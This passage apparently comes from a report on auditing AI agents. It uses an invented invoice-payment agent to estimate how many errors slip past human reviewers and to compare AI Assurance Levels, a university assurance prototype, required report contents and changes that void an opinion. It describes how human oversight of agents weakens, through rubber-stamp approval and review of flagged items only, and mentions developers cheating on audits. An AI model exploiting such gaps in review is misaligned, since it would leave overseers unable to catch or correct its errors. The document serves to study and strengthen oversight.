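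In the earlier example, persuasive explanations raised a clerk's miss rate from 40 to 60 percent. At the higher rate, the clerk would let through up to 60 double payments a month. The manufacturer could therefore make up to 20 more double payments a month without any change in what the agent does. Even clerks who met the 75 percent pass mark suggested earlier would let through up to 25 a month.

These figures are upper limits on a monthly average, and the true number may be far lower. They were also calculated as if the miss rate were known exactly. If 60 of 150 clerks missed an error in the study, a true miss rate of 47 percent is still plausible, which raises the limit from 40 to 47. Each of the two limits has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so the auditor can claim only 90 percent confidence in the result. Huang similarly combines limits for different properties by adding the limits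 and adding their chances of being wrong.

The calculation assumes that the clerk reviews every payment before it goes out. That takes about 333 hours a month, so the manufacturer will be tempted to do less. If the clerk checks a random fifth of payments, up to 88 double payments get through. If the clerk sees only flagged invoices, all 100 get through, because the agent doesn't flag an invoice it is about to pay twice. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes approval requests made after an irreversible action as notification rather than control.

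A clerk can also approve every payment without really reviewing any. *LAAF* (2026) warns that review becomes a formality when reviewers are overloaded or the output is fluent enough. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal et al., 2026) proposes checking the approval log for how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject the agent's output. If they accept everything by reflex, the agent counts as more autonomous than its settings suggest. An auditor who finds that clerks approve payments in three seconds should set m close to 1.

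The calculation also assumes that clerks are no more likely to miss violations than other errors. If the study consisted mostly of wrong totals, it could show a miss rate of 40 percent even though clerks miss 90 percent of double payments, in which case up to 90 a month would get through. Clerks quite likely do miss double payments more often, since a bill reworded from "M8 hex bolts, zinc" to "fasteners per order 771" gives them little to notice. The study therefore needs enough double payments to measure their miss rate separately.

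Improving the agent may make clerks worse at catching its errors. If the software firm halves the violation rate, but clerks miss 80 percent of violations instead of 40 percent because they see fewer, the limit stays at 40. The auditor therefore can't multiply the new violation rate by a miss rate measured before the change.

### Four possible opinions

For each property, the auditor can combine the two branches as follows:

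| | Explanations adequate | Explanations not adequate |
|---|---|---|
| **Property shown** | Favourable on both. The agent can act without approval of each action, within the tested scope. | Favourable on the property only. The manufacturer can't rely on people to catch other kinds of error. |
| **Property not shown** | Conditional. A person must approve each action first, and the report must state how many violations could still get through. | Unfavourable. The agent can prepare payments but not send them. |

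If the auditor has shown that the agent pays only matched invoices but its explanations are poor, the manufacturer's money is fairly safe, but its suppliers are still at risk. The agent that flagged 150 invoices in May and gave the wrong reason was in this position. The manufacturer could keep using it, but people would need to investigate the flags without relying on the agent's reasons. The profile that Hsu and colleagues propose for banking agents covers properties but leaves explainability out of scope, so a buyer who gets such a profile still has to ask about explanations.

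"Not shown" can mean that the auditor found a violation or had too little evidence to decide. The auditor has to state which in the report, since a violation calls for a repair, while too little evidence calls for more testing or better access. If the auditor finds a violation, the manufacturer should normally wait for the repair even when the explanations are good.

### Can a good explanation make up for an unverified property?

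The best argument for relying on careful review is that nobody can write down every property that matters. In one of Huang's phone company runs, the agent read twice that a customer had plenty of data left, told the customer so, and then sold the customer more data for $2. It had checked the price and kept to the size limit, so it broke none of the rules that governed the sale. Checking the action against the agent's own reasons caught the mistake. A clerk may also know things that aren't in any database, such as that a supplier's warehouse burned down last week. For a new agent that handles twenty invoices a day, careful review could be safer than a proof of an incomplete rule.

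However, an explanation only gives someone a chance to notice a violation. It doesn't make the agent violate the property less often. In the coding experiment described earlier, people fixed just 39 percent of silent faults. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* also notes that a user who approves a sensible plan can't catch a wrong detail in one of its steps.

The second side has the stronger case for an agent this busy. To cut 100 violations a month to five through review alone, clerks could miss only 5 percent, far fewer than people missed in the experiments. It would be easier to leave the clerks' miss rate at 40 percent and increase the number of clean runs from 300 to about 2,400. That would lower the limit on the violation rate to 0.125 percent, which leaves five missed violations a month (10,000 × 0.00125 × 0.4).

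Good explanations can therefore reduce the harm from an unverified property, but the auditor still can't report that the property holds. Explanations are a reasonable substitute for verification only when the agent takes few actions, someone can undo them, and the auditor has measured how many errors the reviewers catch. The manufacturer can usually recover a double payment from an honest supplier but probably can't recover money sent to a fraudster's account, so even excellent explanations aren't enough for changes of bank details.

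### AI Assurance Levels

A reader also needs to know how hard the auditor looked. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that develop the most advanced models:

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Expected to be feasible | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access and some internal information | Most of what the company says | Already feasible | $300,000 to $600,000 |
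| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to internals, safety documents, staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
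| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; attested hardware, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections | That well-studied cryptography is sound and nobody has a completely new way to cheat | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

The dates for the upper three levels depended on investment, and the team described its costs as very uncertain. The team recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

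Practice has moved towards AAL-2 since then. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, where it interviewed staff and had access to internal data. An AAL-2 audit would also have to repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that the audited model is the one in use. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter. AAL-3 is much further away because auditors would need the authority to examine any system or decision, and evaluators still see only what the company agrees to show them.

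One objection is that the feasible levels let the company choose its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues do not require someone other than the company to pay the auditor until AAL-3. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* argues that AI safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they selected. The designers of AAL-1 and AAL-2 also admit that these levels are unlikely to detect deliberate fraud. In a conversation published by Lawfare, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker that cheated on emissions tests.

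A single level can also hide a weakness. An auditor might have excellent access but rely on records that the company could have edited, which is why Ghanem and Al-Bander report three separate grades. As a compromise, Hsu and colleagues propose using the lowest of four component levels as the headline level and printing all four in the report.

More access doesn't guarantee a better test, either. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. An auditor could also spend years at AAL-3 on the wrong question. Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that a high grade on their own scale gives "only well-attested irrelevance" if the audit is badly designed, and the same is true of a high AAL.

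The levels are still useful, because a reader who sees "AAL-1" knows that the auditor mostly took the company's word. They suit the invoice agent less well, because they grade audits of whole AI developers, and even the cheapest such audit would probably cost more than a year's wages for the two clerks whose work the agent saves. An auditor of an ordinary agent can borrow the most helpful part, a plain statement of what the auditor took on trust.

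### A prototype tested on two systems

A team at Carnegie Mellon University has built something closer to a working procedure for ordinary organisations. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, call it assurance instead of auditing, because it examines how a team built a system as well as the results, and aims to help the team improve. It has four parts:

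- a chart of who is responsible for what, from the organisation's leaders to the people the system affects
- interview questions for each of those groups
- a rubric that grades the process and the outcome at each stage, from the original business case to monitoring, as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading
- a template for the final report

The whole system then gets one of four ratings. The lowest means the assessors didn't have enough access to judge. The others mean that the system failed to meet baseline expectations, met them without evidence of best practice, or met best practice. A separate rating for inadequate access is sensible because a company that refuses access then can't get the same rating as one that gave access and did badly.

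The researchers tried the procedure on a private firm's tool for tagging business documents, where they interviewed four people, and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, where they interviewed seven. They learned that the firm had built its tool largely because its leaders wanted to show they were doing something with AI. The firm hadn't properly consulted the staff who were meant to use the tool, and one designer described "building something that no one was asking for." The firm never deployed it. At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the tool affected people but had no way to find out.

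Six outside experts mostly found the procedure comprehensive and easy to learn. One thought it was less suitable for general-purpose AI, and another couldn't imagine any of their former employers volunteering for it.

These results show that interviews can uncover problems that no test of a model would find. The researchers collected no data, model results or documentation in either trial, so the results don't show that the procedure can judge whether a system works. The researchers also applied their own method to existing systems, and Kim and colleagues call the evidence exploratory. Neither tool was described as an agent, and the rubric would need new entries for traces, permissions and gates. For the invoice agent, interviews would be a good way to find out whether anyone had asked the clerks what they needed to know, but the auditor would still have to compare the payments with the bank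 statement.

### What the report has to contain

An opinion is only as useful as the details that let a reader apply it. The table draws on the lists in Brundage and colleagues, Hsu and colleagues, and Ghanem and Al-Bander, with invented entries for the invoice agent:

| Item | Entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Scope | Payments up to €10,000; excludes the agent that maintains supplier records, because the software firm refused access |
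| Version | Agent 4.2, with digests of its prompt, tools, permissions and gate, and the model's exact version |
| Access | A working copy and a year of traces, but no training records |
| Evidence | For each conclusion, where the evidence came from, who could have altered it and what period it covers |
| Uncertainty | Up to 47 uncaught double payments a month, with 90 percent confidence; the detector caught 90 of 100 planted violations and wrongly flagged 5 percent of good runs |
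| Dissent | The firm says the clerk study was unrealistically hard; the auditor explains why it disagrees |
| Redactions | Suppliers' names; no conclusion depends on them |
| Signatory | The lead auditor's name |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027, or earlier if a listed change occurs |

The detector's two figures belong together. As Ghanem and Al-Bander point out, a detector can catch every violation simply by flagging everything.

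If a company withholds something without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. In the invoice report, that means treating the supplier-records agent as a possible route for fraud instead of leaving it out of the risk estimate. The company should have a chance to correct factual errors before publication and to have its objections recorded. Its board should get the full report, and the public should get at least a summary that the auditor confirms is fair.

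The signatory has to be a person with the power to refuse to sign, even if AI agents did most of the testing. Brundage and colleagues cite research on financial audits which found that requiring the lead auditor's signature improved results.

### Changes that end the opinion

Traditional assurance cases assume that the system stays fairly stable, as *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) observes, and agents rarely do. Hsu and colleagues therefore want every report to list which changes void it, which require partial retesting and which don't matter. Working through the assurance case one claim at a time gives such a list:

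| Change | Property evidence | Explanation evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The firm switches to a new language model | The gate's proof stands; the 300 runs lapse | The tests of the agent's reasons and the clerk study lapse |
| The agent gets another route to the bank | The gate's proof no longer covers every payment | Stands for the old route |
| Clerks get a new screen | Stands | The clerk study lapses |
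| Clerks stop approving each payment | Stands, but the limit on uncaught double payments lapses | The clerk study no longer limits the harm |
| The firm corrects a spelling mistake in the manual | Stands | Stands |

Most software updates will therefore need only part of the audit again, and a new model is the expensive case.

The list works only if somebody notices the change. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications run on another company's model, which may change without notice. A digest of the software firm's own prompt and code won't reveal this. The contract should require the model's developer to announce changes, and the auditor could rerun a fixed set of invoices every week to look for unannounced ones.

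Hsu and colleagues also mention reversing the default, so that an opinion lapses after a set number of days unless someone renews it with fresh evidence. This rule is probably safer for an agent that its developer updates every week, because an overlooked change could mislead the manufacturer only until the next renewal.
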